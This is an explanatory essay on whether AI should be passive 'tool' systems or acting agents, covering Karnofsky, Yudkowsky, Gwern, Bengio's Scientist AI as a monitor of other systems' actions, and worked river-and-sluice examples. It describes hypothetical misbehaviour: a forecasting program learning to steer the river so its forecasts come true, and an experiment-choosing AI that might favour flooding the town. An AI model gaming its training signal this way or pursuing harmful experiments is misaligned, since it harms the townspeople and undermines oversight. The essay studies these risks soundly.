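Some researchers would prefer not to give models the means to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that people worried about dangerous AI had overlooked what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought much more capable software could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some aim, explain the calculation and the alternatives, and leave people to decide.

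Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that drivers can easily check a route, but a powerful system might propose plans too complicated for anyone to check. Approving such a plan would give people little control over it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that active systems would outcompete passive ones. He reasoned that waiting for a person to approve every step is slow and expensive, and that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations will learn better than one that can't.

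The second advantage can be large. Suppose the cellar floods whenever the river passes some unknown level between 0 and 1,000 centimetres. Someone who could set the river at will would try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten tests would find the critical level to within a centimetre, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Someone who could only watch the river, with its level varying randomly from night to night, would need about 2,000 nights to narrow it down as far on average. But the town's twenty years of records already cover more than 7,000 nights. So an active learner may be much faster without learning anything that a patient observer couldn't.

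Gwern's economic prediction has largely come true, since developers have added tools and reinforcement learning to models that began as text predictors. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes scaling up passive training as the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024, and the systems that now act were built on its results. Gwern's argument about learning also applies to systems with only limited freedom to act. For example, a training program that chooses which of the town's old records to study next gains some of the same advantage without doing anything to the river.

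Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the most developed proposal for a passive system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

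One proposed use is to check what other AI systems are about to do. Suppose a system wants to open the sluice, and two theories about the river fit the records. The first, with a probability of 0.9, implies a 1 per cent risk of a flood. The second, with a probability of 0.1, implies a 50 per cent risk. The Scientist AI would combine them:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

If the town allows no action with a risk above 5 per cent, the sluice stays shut. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have allowed the sluice to open.

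People would act on the system's answers, as a dam keeper acts on river forecasts, and this can cause trouble even if nobody gives the system a goal. Suppose the sluice keeper holds the river at level 6 whenever the town's program forecasts 6, but leaves the river alone when it forecasts anything else. If engineers train the program on what happens afterwards, it will learn to forecast 6 every day, since that forecast always comes true. It would then be controlling the river to make its forecasts accurate. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring a system only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so that the forecasts that count towards training can't affect the river. But the town then has to ignore some forecasts, possibly including a correct flood warning.

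Bengio and colleagues also want the Scientist AI to speed up research, partly by helping people plan experiments. If hydrologists opened the sluice on a dry day at its suggestion, the AI would be in an action loop and could learn about causes without preferring a low river to a high one. But it would still need a standard for choosing experiments, such as how much each would reveal, and deliberately flooding the town might rank very highly if that were the only standard.
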